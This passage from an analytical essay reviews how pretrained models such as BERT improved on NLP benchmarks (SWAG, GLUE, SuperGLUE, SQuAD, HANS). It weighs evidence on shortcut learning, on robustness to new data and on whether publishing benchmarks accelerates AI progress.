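The new gap is partly a product of how the researchers built the dataset. Using BERT as the filter guarantees that the questions will be hard for BERT. Selection also raised the human score. On the video captions, it rose from 60% to 94% after the researchers replaced endings that workers found realistic and kept the contexts on which workers agreed most. Still, BERT's failure to transfer from SWAG to a closely related dataset is hard to reconcile with the idea that it had learned to predict what happens next.

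SWAG therefore supports the claim that methods drove the scores, but it weakens the claim that general methods bring general ability. The pretrained network learned SWAG's flaws from labelled examples, which produced a gain specific to that benchmark without any engineer having to study the flaws or design for them.

### Tasks outside the four benchmarks

A general method should also help on tasks that GLUE, SuperGLUE and SQuAD leave out. Devlin and colleagues tested BERT on one of these, CoNLL-2003, in which a system must find the names of people, places and organisations in news text. BERT's F1 was 92.8, above ELMo's 92.2 but below the 93.1 that a system by Alan Akbik and colleagues had already reached in 2018.

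BERT thus set no record here. The table compares how far it moved from an ELMo-based system towards a perfect score on several tasks:

share closed = (BERT − ELMo) ÷ (100 − ELMo)

| Task | ELMo-based system | BERT | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL-2003 names (F1) | 92.2 | 92.8 | 8% |
| MRPC (F1) | 84.9 | 89.3 | 29% |
| RTE | 56.8 | 70.1 | 31% |
| SQuAD 1.1 (F1, one network) | 85.8 | 91.8 | 42% |
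| SST-2 | 90.4 | 94.9 | 47% |
| QNLI | 79.8 | 92.7 | 64% |
| SWAG | 59.2 | 86.3 | 66% |

ELMo and Akbik's system also used pretrained networks, so the result is not evidence against pretraining. It shows that BERT's particular design mattered much less for finding names than for the tasks on the big leaderboards. Fine-tuning the whole network also mattered little. When Devlin and colleagues froze the smaller BERT and passed its internal vectors to a separate network, as ELMo's users did, it scored 96.1 on the development set, compared with 96.4 with fine-tuning.

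One explanation is that BERT is strongest at comparing two texts, which finding names doesn't require. But SST-2 doesn't require it either, and BERT closed 47% of the distance there. Another explanation is that finding names in news text is an old and nearly solved problem, and that labelling errors make the last few points unreachable. It isn't possible to tell from one dataset which explanation is right.

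The evidence from coreference and parsing is less complete. Coreference means working out which words refer to the same person or thing. Wang and colleagues tried BERT on GAP, a set of passages with ambiguous pronouns, while they were choosing tasks for SuperGLUE. BERT scored 91.0 F1 and people scored 94.9 on a simplified version that only required choosing between two names or neither. Wang and colleagues also list parsing, the recovery of a sentence's grammatical structure, among the tasks that had proved amenable to pretraining, and cite a 2019 parser by Nikita Kitaev and colleagues. Both examples fit the general-method account, but the GAP score doesn't show how much BERT improved on earlier systems, because there is no earlier score to compare it with.

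### What GLUE's design rewarded

The argument that benchmarks influence the direction of research begins with GLUE's stated purpose, to "spur development of generalizable NLU systems". Wang and colleagues made two design decisions for that purpose.

GLUE was in effect designed to favor models that share knowledge across tasks, because it included tasks with few training examples. An entrant could train a separate network for each task from scratch, but "GLUE: A Multi-Task Benchmark and Analysis Platform for Natural Language Understanding" predicted in April 2018 that the small datasets would eventually make this approach uncompetitive and that good scores would require sharing knowledge between tasks.

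The benchmarks also placed almost no limits on how a system could read its input. SentEval, an earlier collection of sentence tasks, tested only systems that turn each sentence into a vector separately. For an inference task, such a system has to fit everything in the premise that any hypothesis might depend on into one vector. GLUE also allowed systems that read both sentences together, which can check the hypothesis against the premise word by word.

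BERT, which reads both sentences as one input, depended on that freedom. Devlin and colleagues note that the vector it uses for classification is not a meaningful summary of a sentence until after fine-tuning. BERT would have looked much less impressive if SentEval had remained the standard test. decaNLP, a rival benchmark from June 2018, would also have suited BERT badly, because it recast ten tasks as question answering and prohibited parameters specific to any one task, which rules out BERT's separate output layers. In the SuperGLUE paper, Wang and colleagues write that GLUE's lack of such restrictions seems to have suited recent work, and they call GLUE a "testbed and showcase" for GPT and BERT.

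However, existing methods also shaped the benchmark. Wang and colleagues allowed sentences to interact because the best systems for translation, question answering and inference already worked that way. GLUE removed an obstacle that SentEval would have posed, but researchers already had the idea of letting sentences interact. Without GLUE, BERT could still have shown its strength on SQuAD, MNLI and SWAG. GLUE's most plausible effect is on adoption, because its single score made it easy for other teams to see that one pretrained network was ahead on almost every task.

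### The benchmark lottery

Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) go further in *The Benchmark Lottery*, arguing that a method can seem superior because it happens to fit the tests a research community has settled on. Reviewers ask for results on the usual benchmark, researchers supply them, and methods that fit it attract more tuning and follow-up work. Dehghani's team checked papers on improving pretrained language models that had more than 500 citations, and all of them reported GLUE scores.

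GLUE is one of Dehghani and colleagues' main examples. They count seven of its eight tasks as matching tasks, in which a system relates two texts, though GLUE actually has nine tasks, seven of which use pairs. Transformers have an advantage in this format because they compare every word in one text with every word in the other. They add that this advantage is often useless in practice. A search engine can compute a vector for each document in advance, but a network that reads the query and document together has to run again for every pair. They suggest that if the tasks had been different but equally reasonable, the field might have put more effort into pretrained convolutional networks, which process text through small sliding windows.

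"The Benchmark Lottery" shows how much the choice of tasks matters by re-ranking 55 models by their SuperGLUE scores on every subset of the eight tasks. Across the 70 possible subsets of four tasks, six different models came first, and there were almost 60 different top-three rankings.

This is good evidence that task choice determines which system ranks higher when scores are close. It is weaker evidence about the jump from earlier systems to BERT, which was large. BERT led on all eight GLUE tasks in Devlin and colleagues' comparison, so it would have led on any subset of them. The pair format also doesn't explain BERT's lead over GPT very well, since both are Transformers that take the two texts as one input, and BERT's largest gain over GPT came on CoLA, where the input is a single sentence.

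GLUE's launch results also suggest that letting a network compare two texts did little by itself. Adding attention between the two sentences to Wang and colleagues' ELMo-based networks raised the overall score by only 0.1 points with separate training for each task, and by 2.3 points with joint training. Such comparison became a large advantage only when combined with much better pretraining.

The chronology also limits the argument. Dai and Le, ULMFiT and ELMo all used pretrained recurrent networks and predate GLUE, so researchers had settled on pretraining before GLUE existed. The convolutional alternative would also have used pretraining. GLUE could have influenced only the choice of architecture and pretraining exercise after April 2018. Dehghani and colleagues may well be right about that influence, but they offer the convolutional alternative as a possibility and do not test it.

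### SuperGLUE's task selection and comparisons of speed

SuperGLUE took longer to saturate than GLUE, but Wang and colleagues had assembled GLUE before BERT existed and screened SuperGLUE's tasks against BERT. The table lists six that they discarded. The difference in saturation time therefore doesn't reliably measure how fast the field was moving or how hard people were working on each benchmark.

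| Discarded task | What it tests | Human | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAWS-Wiki | same meaning or not | 84 | 91.9 |
| Quora Insincere Questions (F1) | sincere question or not | 66.7 | 67.2 |
| Empathetic Reactions (correlation × 100) | empathy and distress in responses to news | 40 | 50 |
| GAP (F1) | who a pronoun refers to | 94.9 | 91.0 |
| Query Well-Formedness | well-formed question or not | 88.4 | 82.3 |
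| Ultra-Fine Entity Typing (F1) | whether a description fits a phrase | 60.2 | 55.0 |

(The Empathetic Reactions row averages two scores. BERT equalled people on empathy and beat them on distress.)

On the eight tasks that Wang and colleagues kept, BERT trailed people by an average of 20.8 points. On the six in the table it was slightly ahead on average. Counting all fourteen equally, the gap would have been

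(8 × 20.8 − 3.2) ÷ 14 ≈ 11.7 points,

where 3.2 is BERT's total lead on the discarded tasks. This is only a rough figure, because the human scores on three of those tasks are low partly for want of good annotator training. It still suggests that selection nearly doubled the distance that later systems had to cover.

Selection can also make later progress look faster than it was. Wang and colleagues kept tasks partly because BERT did badly on them, and some of its failures were peculiar to BERT or to how they had trained it. A different system could improve on those tasks without being better in general, and some already had. On COPA, for instance, the best published result in May 2019 was 84.4, while Wang and colleagues' best system scored 73.8. If they had used the best published score wherever it was higher, SuperGLUE's overall starting score would have been about 73.8 instead of 71.5,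 so published systems had already achieved the first 2.3 points of apparent progress when the benchmark appeared.

These two effects mean that months to saturation on GLUE and SuperGLUE are not directly comparable, because the two benchmarks did not start with the same room for improvement. Neither effect makes SuperGLUE a bad benchmark, since it was designed to leave that room.

Wang and colleagues also used the selection rules to influence methods. They turned down QuAC, a set of question-answering dialogues, and STREUSLE, which labels words and phrases by meaning, because the formats differed too much from those of the other tasks. They worried that entrants would work on task-specific designs instead of general-purpose techniques. They also left out some text generation tasks because the automatic scores agreed poorly with human judgement. This was sensible, but it favoured networks like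 BERT, which classify text, over networks like GPT, which can also write it.

### A wider survey of benchmarks

All these comparisons involve a few tasks chosen for a reason. In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) looked at 3,765 benchmarks, 1,318 for language and the rest for computer vision. They took the scores from Papers With Code, a public website that collected benchmark results, and sorted the tasks and metrics by hand.

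They then grouped each series of record scores by the shape of its curve over time, using only series with at least five entries over at least a year. That left 1,079 series from 654 benchmarks.

| Shape of the curve | Series | Share |
|---|---|---|
| steady growth | 460 | 43% |
| early rise, then a plateau | 378 | 35% |
| long plateau, then a burst | 241 | 22% |

If publishing a benchmark set off progress, its scores should rise early or grow steadily. If progress depended on a method that came later, as seems to have happened with RTE, scores should show a long plateau followed by a burst. More than a fifth of the series have that shape. The other shapes don't identify a cause, because steady growth could come from steadily improving methods or from steady work on the benchmark.

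To compare benchmarks with different metrics, Ott and colleagues expressed each new record as a share of the total improvement:

*r*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − *R*ᵢ₋₁) ÷ (*M* − *A*),

where *R*ᵢ is the new record, *R*ᵢ₋₁ the one before it, *A* the first recorded score and *M* the last. In language tasks, they found modest relative improvements until 2018 and then "a slight clustering" of large ones around 2018 and 2019. They suggest that language capabilities may have jumped while the benchmarks still had room to register it. From 2019 on, many language benchmarks had no new records, and this did not affect any particular type of task more than others.

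The timing fits the arrival of GPT and BERT, and a general method would produce this spread across tasks. But the measure could create part of the pattern. The values of *r* for any benchmark add up to 1, so a benchmark with two improvements after its first score has an average *r* of 0.5, and one with ten has an average of 0.1. Researchers introduced many benchmarks in 2018 and 2019, and large values of *r* are likely when many benchmarks have short histories.

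The data are also incomplete. Ott and colleagues checked a random sample of 365 papers and estimated that Papers With Code held only about a third of the record-setting results for the datasets they examined. When an intermediate record is missing, two moderate steps look like one large one, so progress seems more sudden than it was. About half of the 3,765 benchmarks had results from fewer than three points in time.

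The survey also found that researchers created new language benchmarks at an increasing rate between 2015 and 2018, just before the burst, especially in question answering, information extraction, text classification and summarisation. Counts by year don't show whether the new benchmarks encouraged researchers to build better general methods or whether growing interest in neural networks produced both the benchmarks and the methods.

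## Whether the gains held on new data

The gains on SQuAD 1.1 largely held on new questions. More than 100 systems kept nearly all of their F1 on new Wikipedia passages. Systems that scored higher on SQuAD also tended to score higher on news, Reddit posts and product reviews, although their scores fell far more than people's did on Reddit posts and reviews. Systems did much worse on tests built to expose shortcuts, and in 2019 BERT failed parts of one such test almost completely. These results suggest that the systems improved broadly, but by less than their scores implied.

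Benchmark-specific engineering alone would not have produced gains that carried over in this way.

### New test sets for SQuAD

In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020), Miller, Krauth and colleagues repeated SQuAD's procedure to build four new test sets, each from a different kind of text. One uses 48 Wikipedia articles, as they stood around June 2016, from the list of 10,000 that SQuAD's builders had sampled. The other three use New York Times articles, Reddit posts, and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. The researchers matched the paragraph lengths to SQuAD's and gave crowdworkers the same instructions, web form and time per paragraph. Each set has roughly 8,000 to 10,000 questions.

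Teams competing on SQuAD had to upload working systems, so Miller and colleagues could run over 100 of them, unchanged, on the new questions. The researchers also answered about 1,000 questions from each set, after practising on 500 and comparing their answers with the correct ones.

| New test set | Average F1 lost by systems | F1 lost by people | Slope | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
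| New York Times | 3.8 | 0.1 | 1.02 | 0.97 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 2.9 | 1.19 | 0.90 |
| Amazon | 17.4 | 3.0 | 1.36 | 0.89 |

The slope is the number of extra F1 points on the new set associated with each extra F1 point on SQuAD. R² is the share of the variation in new scores explained by a linear fit on the SQuAD scores. Even on Amazon reviews, where scores fell the most, a system's SQuAD score predicts its new score well.

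When the researchers took SQuAD themselves, they scored an F1 of 95.1, almost 4 points above the published human baseline of 91.2. XLNet's leaderboard score was also 95.1, so the best system had only matched people who had practised.

### Overfitting and a change of text

A score can fall on new data for two reasons. One is overfitting to the test set, which can happen when a team submits many versions and keeps changes that help on those particular test questions but not on others of the same kind. The other is a change in the type of text. A system may have learned patterns that hold in Wikipedia articles but not in product reviews, and it will then lose points on reviews even if its developers never looked at the test set.

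Miller and colleagues separate these effects with an identity. Let *S* be the old test set, *D* the whole population of questions it came from, *S′* and *D′* the new equivalents, and *L* a system's average error:

*L*(*S*) − *L*(*S′*) = [*L*(*S*) − *L*(*D*)] + [*L*(*D*) − *L*(*D′*)] + [*L*(*D′*) − *L*(*S′*)]

- *L*(*S*) − *L*(*D*) is the effect of overfitting to the old test set.
- *L*(*D*) − *L*(*D′*) is the effect of changing the kind of text.
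- *L*(*D′*) − *L*(*S′*) is chance in drawing the new sample, which on the new Wikipedia set is about 0.6 points of F1 either way.

The new Wikipedia set has nearly the same kind of text as SQuAD, so overfitting should account for most of any loss. Systems lost 1.5 points on average, and people lost more, which suggests that the new questions are slightly harder or noisier. Miller and colleagues also found that scores on the new questions rose in an almost straight line with SQuAD scores. Overfitting should have hurt the latest systems most, because their developers had seen the most earlier results, so their scores on new questions would have leveled off while their SQuAD scores kept rising.

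This is strong evidence that repeated submission did not produce the rise on SQuAD 1.1. It doesn't rule out that effect on GLUE, where some test sets are tiny. SQuAD 1.1 has 9,533 test questions, but GLUE's WNLI has only 146, so a few lucky changes could move its score by several points.

Changing the text had a much larger effect, as these F1 scores show.

| System | SQuAD 1.1 | New Wikipedia | Amazon |
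|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 77.2 | 76.5 | 56.2 |
| BiDAF with self-attention and ELMo | 85.9 | 83.8 | 69.2 |
| BERT | 92.7 | 90.8 | 80.8 |
| XLNet-123 | 94.9 | 92.2 | 85.7 |
| XLNet | 95.1 | 92.3 | 81.7 |
| People | 95.1 | 92.4 | 92.1 |

BERT's F1 was higher than BiDAF's by 15.5 points on SQuAD, 14.3 on the new Wikipedia set and 24.6 on Amazon reviews. The Amazon lead overstates BERT's improvement, because BiDAF's low score there left more room to improve. BERT closed 68% of the gap between BiDAF's F1 and 100 on SQuAD and 56% on Amazon, so most but not all of the improvement carried over.

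The same straight lines also fit older networks designed for SQuAD. Their designs were specialized for finding spans in a paragraph but not for SQuAD's articles, so they too were more general than the term "benchmark-specific engineering" suggests.

Nobody has a good explanation for the losses on Reddit and Amazon. Miller and colleagues checked whether the new sets contained more of the answer types that systems find hard. On Reddit, the difference in answer types predicted a loss of 2 to 3 points, but the observed loss was 14.0. Differences in sentence structure and in the reasoning required explained no more. Some individual results were also odd. XLNet lost almost 10 points of F1 and 40 of exact match on the New York Times set, while XLNet-123, which had nearly the same SQuAD score, had no comparable drop.

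For all four sets, as for SQuAD, crowdworkers wrote every question while looking at the paragraph that answered it. A shortcut that exploits how people write such questions would therefore work on the new sets too.

### Adversarial sentences in SQuAD

One likely shortcut is to look for the part of the paragraph that shares the most words with the question. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tested for this shortcut by adding a misleading sentence to the end of each paragraph. A program replaced some of the question's names, numbers and other words, generated a fake answer of the right type, and combined the altered question and fake answer into a statement. Crowdworkers then corrected the grammar and removed any sentence that contradicted the true answer.

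Jia and Liang tested a version of BiDAF on the question "What is the name of the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII?" It correctly answered John Elway, based on the accompanying paragraph. When they added "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV" to the paragraph, BiDAF's answer changed to Jeff Dean, although the new sentence concerns a different number and a different game.

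When Jia and Liang tried up to five such sentences per question and counted only the worst answer, the average F1 of sixteen systems fell from 75.4 to 36.4. The human score fell from 92.6 to 79.5, mostly because people given several attempts will make a mistake on one of them. In a fairer comparison, which used a single random sentence, people lost 3.4 points and the systems lost about 29.

All sixteen systems came before BERT. Miller and colleagues later ran the five-sentence test on their much larger collection, which included BERT and XLNet. A system that scored 10 points higher on SQuAD typically scored about 15 points higher on the adversarial version, though with more scatter than on natural text (R² of 0.73). So as systems improved on the leaderboard, they also became more resistant to the adversarial sentences. SQuAD 2.0, which Jia and Liang helped build, tests for the same weakness.

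### Clues in the inference data

For MNLI and the older SNLI, crowdworkers read a premise and wrote three hypotheses: one that the premise entailed, one that it contradicted and one that it left open. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* that the workers fell into habits. They often wrote contradictions by adding words such as "no", "never" or "nothing", open hypotheses by adding a reason or purpose, and entailed hypotheses by replacing a specific word with a vaguer one.

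To measure how well these habits predict the label, Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. Nobody can know whether a hypothesis follows from a premise without seeing the premise, yet the classifier was right on 67.0% of SNLI and 53.9% of MNLI's familiar genres. Always giving the most common label would score about 35%. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) cites a study by Adam Poliak and colleagues in which, on six of ten inference datasets, hypothesis-only models did better than always giving the most common label.

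To test whether systems relied on such clues, Gururangan and colleagues split the test items into easy ones, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. DIIN, a strong system from before BERT, scored 87.6% on the easy MNLI items and 64.1% on the hard ones. Much of its success came from items with clues, but 64.1% is far above guessing, so it had also learned something from the premises.

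The results for RoBERTa are more recent and more mixed. In *Adversarial NLI* (2019), people wrote inference examples over three rounds to fool trained models. Trained only on these examples, RoBERTa scored 43.3% and 43.0% on the test sets of the later two rounds. A version that saw only the hypotheses scored 42.6% and 41.5%, so the premises helped the full model very little. These scores are low partly because the examples were selected for fooling such models. The full RoBERTa model also scored about 86% on MNLI without any of MNLI's training labels, which it could not have done if it had learned only one dataset's clues. BERT needed almost six times as many examples, drawn from SNLI and MNLI themselves, to match that score.

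### HANS

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test called HANS around three shortcuts for inference. The broadest is word overlap, the assumption that a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its own words. Two pairs show why this is hard to detect with ordinary data:

- "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge".
- "The actor was paid by the judge" does not entail "The actor paid the judge".

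Every content word of the hypothesis appears in both premises, so a system that relies on overlap answers "entailed" both times. It gets the first pair right without working out who paid whom. The other two shortcuts are special cases of overlap. One is to assume that a premise entails any unbroken run of its words, and the other is to assume that it entails any complete clause or phrase within it. But "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not entail "The artist slept".

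McCoy and colleagues generated 30,000 pairs from templates, half of them entailed, and tested BERT and three older systems that they had trained on MNLI. All four were almost always right when the answer was "entailed". On the other pairs, most accuracies were below 10%, while guessing would give 50%. BERT did better than the others on the word-overlap pairs but was still far below chance. It was right 39% of the time on pairs such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor", and was never right when the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object.

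BERT probably had the grammatical knowledge it needed, but fine-tuning on MNLI did little to reward the use of word order. McCoy and colleagues cite earlier work by Yoav Goldberg in which the same pretrained network did well at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling subject from object. They also found that adding HANS-like examples to the training data reduced the failures.

*UNMASK* (2026) gives a sharper version of this result. With ordinary fine-tuning, the smaller BERT scored 84.6% on MNLI and 9.5% on HANS's non-entailed word-overlap pairs. After a procedure that identifies shortcuts and discourages the network from using them, it scored 83.7% and 54.3%. Scores on the HANS pairs varied a lot between training runs, but the difference is still large. Two versions of one pretrained network can therefore be less than a point apart on MNLI and about 45 points apart on pairs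 where relying on word overlap gives the wrong answer.

These results are for an old model and do not describe the systems of 2026. Researchers still use HANS, mostly to study what fine-tuning does to newer open models. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) uses it to measure this blind spot in Llama 2 after fine-tuning on MNLI. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) fine-tuned LLaMA and Qwen models on a small part of MNLI and got higher HANS accuracy with a different training method than with ordinary fine-tuning, mainly on the non-entailed pairs. On a related task, *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) found that large language models mostly did better on inference items about metaphors when the two sentences shared more words.

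Some sensitivity to overlap thus remains in models newer than BERT. But a current commercial model normally answers from instructions, without fine-tuning on MNLI, and may never have learned that dataset's shortcuts. Its HANS score could be much higher or lower than that of a model fine-tuned on MNLI.

### GLUE's diagnostic set

GLUE includes a diagnostic test set that does not count towards the overall score. Wang and colleagues took sentences from news, Reddit, Wikipedia and academic papers and edited them slightly to make pairs whose labels depend on a particular feature of language. They labelled each pair in both directions, which gave 1,100 examples. For instance, "I have never seen a hummingbird" entails "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying", but the reverse does not hold. Because the sentences in a pair are so alike, word overlap is a poor predictor of the label. Classifiers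 given only the hypothesis scored close to chance.

The measure is *R*₃, a version of Matthews correlation for three labels, with a maximum of 1. Six language-processing researchers averaged 0.80 on a sample of 100 examples. The best system at GLUE's launch, an ELMo-based network, scored 0.28. By July 2019, when XLNet had passed the human baseline on GLUE itself, systems had reached only 0.42:

(0.42 − 0.28) ÷ (0.80 − 0.28) = 0.14 ÷ 0.52 ≈ 27%

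Wang and colleagues report that systems improved on double negation but still had trouble with other features. The systems sometimes scored below chance on sentences with "or" and on sentences where a negative reverses which conclusions follow.

Wang and colleagues chose the examples to be hard and warned against treating the set as a benchmark or as a guide to general performance, so the 27% doesn't measure how much of GLUE's progress was real. The shortfall shrank quickly. SuperGLUE kept the examples with two labels instead of three, and on that version BERT scored 0.23, BERT++ 0.38 and crowdworkers 0.77. In November 2019, T5 narrowed the gap to 10 points. Nobody had trained T5 on those examples, so its improvement there is better evidence of a general gain than its improvement on tasks with training sets.

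### Pretrained systems compared with older ones

A system that fails a stress test is not necessarily worse than its predecessors. *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared old and new systems on seven language datasets, using test text that differed in realistic ways from the training data. Pretrained Transformers lost substantially less accuracy than word-count models, convolutional networks and recurrent networks. More varied pretraining text could improve robustness further, but larger networks were not necessarily more robust.

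The SQuAD results show the same pattern. On Amazon reviews, BiDAF lost 21.0 points of F1, BiDAF with ELMo lost 16.7 and BERT lost 11.9. If BERT had gained its lead mainly by fitting SQuAD more closely, it should have lost more than BiDAF.

Pretraining's advantage does not extend to every kind of change in the data. Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022), in *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness*, compared ten models on noisy data and found the pretrained ones less robust than the traditional ones. Pretraining seems to have helped more reliably with clean text from a different source than with corrupted data.

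### How a broad gain and an inflated score fit together

A benchmark score counts both the items a system gets right by reading and those it gets right by a shortcut. Pretraining can improve the reading while fine-tuning supplies the shortcuts, and SWAG is an extreme example. Most shortcuts still work on new text collected by a similar procedure, so scores hold up. HANS and the adversarial sentences were designed to remove these shortcuts.

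MNLI's own contents show how BERT could score so well there and so badly on HANS. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training examples that fit the word-overlap rule and 261 that break it, so the rule is right in

2,158 ÷ (2,158 + 261) ≈ 89%

of the cases it covers. A network that adopts it loses almost nothing. But those cases make up only about 0.6% of MNLI's 393,000 training examples, which means that the strict rule cannot be what produced BERT's high score either. HANS shows that BERT guessed wrongly about sentences that its training data hardly covered. It doesn't show that BERT's gains on the other 99% were illusory, although looser versions of the rule, and clues in the hypotheses, may have contributed to them.

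The shortcuts also don't easily explain why scores rose when they did. The clues in MNLI were available to every system that trained on it, and the older systems relied on overlap even more than BERT did. A stronger network may learn the clues faster, so some of the rise probably came from better use of them. But that doesn't explain how RoBERTa scored 86% on MNLI without MNLI's training labels, or why BERT had smaller drops in score on Amazon reviews.

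### Schlangen's argument that the benchmarks were too narrow

In *Targeting the Benchmark* (2020), the computational linguist David Schlangen objects to inferring language understanding from benchmark scores. He points out that an intelligence test examines a person who learned to think elsewhere, whereas these benchmarks supply the training material as well as the test. A high score therefore shows that a learning method can learn a task from one dataset. To claim more, researchers need a reason to think that the task requires a wider ability, and evidence that success carries over to other datasets and tasks that require it. Schlangen found little systematic work on that connection.

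By June 2023 the top SuperGLUE system scored 91.3, against the human baseline of 89.8. Schlangen (2023), in *On General Language Understanding*, argues that this could mean either that machines had achieved general language understanding or that the benchmarks had failed to capture its breadth, and he reports a consensus for the latter. People learn language in face-to-face conversation, where they share a situation and can interrupt, question and correct each other. The large benchmarks instead test the reading of self-contained text by someone who cannot reply. Schlangen finds this worrying because benchmarks help set the research agenda, so abilities they omit may be studied less.

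He is right that a system scoring above 89.8 has only passed a threshold on eight tasks, and HANS shows how much such a threshold can miss. But a narrow test can still reflect a broad gain. A reading test covers very little of what schoolchildren do with language, yet a child who improves on it will usually read other texts better too. Miller and colleagues' straight lines are similar evidence for SQuAD, since each gain there came with a gain on text that no entrant had seen.

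Schlangen's earlier paper supplies part of this reply. He reasons that if adding one pretrained model improves systems for many tasks, what that model has learned must be something those tasks share. This supports a general gain across tasks like the ones tested, but it is not evidence about conversation, which none of the four benchmarks tested.

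## What the case can show in the present dispute over publishing benchmarks

The systems of 2018 to 2021 improved broadly, though their scores overstated the improvement. This is somewhat reassuring for anyone who wants to publish a benchmark without speeding up AI. The case is fairly good evidence that adding one more benchmark to a crowded field changes little, but it is weak evidence about the effect of benchmarks as a group and almost no evidence about investment. Developers have also since changed how they train models, in ways that can make a published test more useful to them.

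### Three positions on publishing

In *Is benchmarking AI capabilities positive EV?* (EV stands for expected value), Charlie_Guthmann (2026) asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum whether measuring AI capabilities does more good than harm. The post listed better forecasts, early warnings and tools for verifying treaties as possible benefits, and faster AI development as a possible harm.

Michael Dickens replied that faster development was by far the biggest downside. He said benchmarks speed up development by making capability growth more visible, which attracts investment, and by helping companies learn how to build more powerful systems. Another participant, NickLaing, largely agreed and added that clear targets intensify the race between companies.

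Dickens also doubts that benchmarks work as warnings. He pointed out that AI companies had recently found that their latest models might cross thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and had released them anyway. He thinks investors act on benchmark results, while the people who could restrain AI mostly ignore them. He gave examples of ignored warnings but none of a benchmark prompting investment.

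A commenter on the forum LessWrong argued the opposite in 2025, writing that capabilities are "not bottlenecked on benchmarks" because developers do not need more benchmarks to find out where their models could improve. A related argument is that the leading companies already have internal tests, so publishing a benchmark mainly informs everyone else.

Truong, Wang and colleagues agree with Dickens that benchmarks speed up progress, but they count this as a benefit. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, they write that public benchmarks "fueled rapid progress" and give GLUE as the example because, they say, systems saturated it within a year. It took nearly 15 months and, more importantly, fast saturation doesn't show that a benchmark influenced progress. Scores on SWAG rose even faster, and most of that rise came from a method older than SWAG.

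### The argument from the GLUE era

Somebody who sides with the LessWrong commenter could use the events of 2018 to 2021 like this:

1. Scores on many benchmarks rose together.
2. One general method, pretraining followed by fine-tuning, explains the rise.
3. So no single benchmark's release made much difference to progress.
4. So releasing a benchmark today makes little difference either.

Scores rose together on GLUE, SuperGLUE and SQuAD 2.0, though SQuAD 1.1 is an exception. The benchmarks overlap, so the joint rise is weaker evidence than it looks.

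Pretraining also best explains most of the rise in scores on those three benchmarks. The main qualification is that pretrained models needed the benchmarks' own labelled examples to reach the human baselines, so benchmark builders supplied or collected some of the training data.

The trouble starts with the inference from a general method to the unimportance of any benchmark.

### What a joint rise rules out

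Write the gain on benchmark *i* over some period as

Δᵢ = λᵢ*G* + *s*ᵢ,

where *G* is progress in general methods, λᵢ is how strongly benchmark *i* responds to such progress, and *s*ᵢ is the gain from work that helps on that benchmark alone. If benchmark-specific engineering had produced most of the gains, the *s*ᵢ would be large, and they would depend on how much effort each benchmark happened to attract. Scores would then rise at different times and rates. When they rise together, *G* is probably doing most of the work.

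But *G* has causes too, and benchmarks could be among them:

*G* = *G*₀ + *D* + *I*

Here *G*₀ is the progress researchers would have made without published benchmarks. *D* is directional influence, the extra progress made because benchmarks led researchers to more productive general methods. It could be negative if benchmarks led them to worse ones. *I* is the extra progress from the money and people that leaderboards attracted.

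Suppose *G*₀ is 10, *D* is 2 and *I* is 3. Benchmarks then account for a third of all general progress, and a score with λ = 1 rises by 15 points instead of 10. A table of scores can't show this, because *D* and *I* raise every score in the same proportions as *G*₀ does.

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) shows that benchmarks can influence a general method in this way. The researchers chose pretraining text to match particular benchmarks. They first targeted ten benchmarks one at a time, and each selection of text achieved or tied for the best score on its target. But some selections lowered scores on other benchmarks. Text chosen for Winogrande, a set of pronoun puzzles, also helped on another language test but hurt performance on MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. When the researchers targeted all ten benchmarks at once, these trade-offs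 disappeared, and the model ranked between first and fourth on every benchmark.

They then targeted a different, varied set of benchmarks and tested the models on the original ten. After an initial plateau, each addition to the variety of targets improved scores on the untargeted ten. Choosing text to match a single domain did not improve them. The average on the ten was 56.0 with no target domain, 52.3 with GitHub code as the target and 52.6 with scientific papers.

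Someone who saw only the scores would correctly conclude that a better general method had arrived, but the benchmarks had determined which text the network was trained on. A system can therefore be a general method and still be influenced by benchmarks. This does not show that the same thing happened with BERT, whose developers simply used books and Wikipedia.

### One benchmark and all benchmarks

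The argument also depends on how many benchmarks it covers, because several together can have a large effect even if each has none on its own. Suppose a laboratory wants to choose between two pretraining objectives and can use any of three equally good public tests. Withdrawing one test would make no difference, but withdrawing all three would leave the laboratory unable to compare the objectives unless it built its own test.

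Language research in 2018 was somewhat like this, since BERT's developers had other tests besides GLUE. The parts of the pretraining recipe also predate GLUE, so GLUE's release probably mattered little to the recipe's invention, though it may have affected its later adoption. The dates don't support the same conclusion about SQuAD, which is older.

This result is somewhat useful to a researcher deciding whether to publish another test of an ability that several tests already cover. The other tests will remain whatever the researcher decides, so the researcher needs to know the effect of a single release. A funder whose policy covers hundreds of benchmarks has to consider their combined effect, and the GLUE case shows much less about that.

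### Current models also rise together

Joint movement did not end with BERT. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. They gave every model *m* a capability *C* and every benchmark *b* a difficulty *D* and a slope α, and fitted these numbers to 1,324 scores:

score(*m*, *b*) = σ(α(*b*) × (*C*(*m*) − *D*(*b*)))

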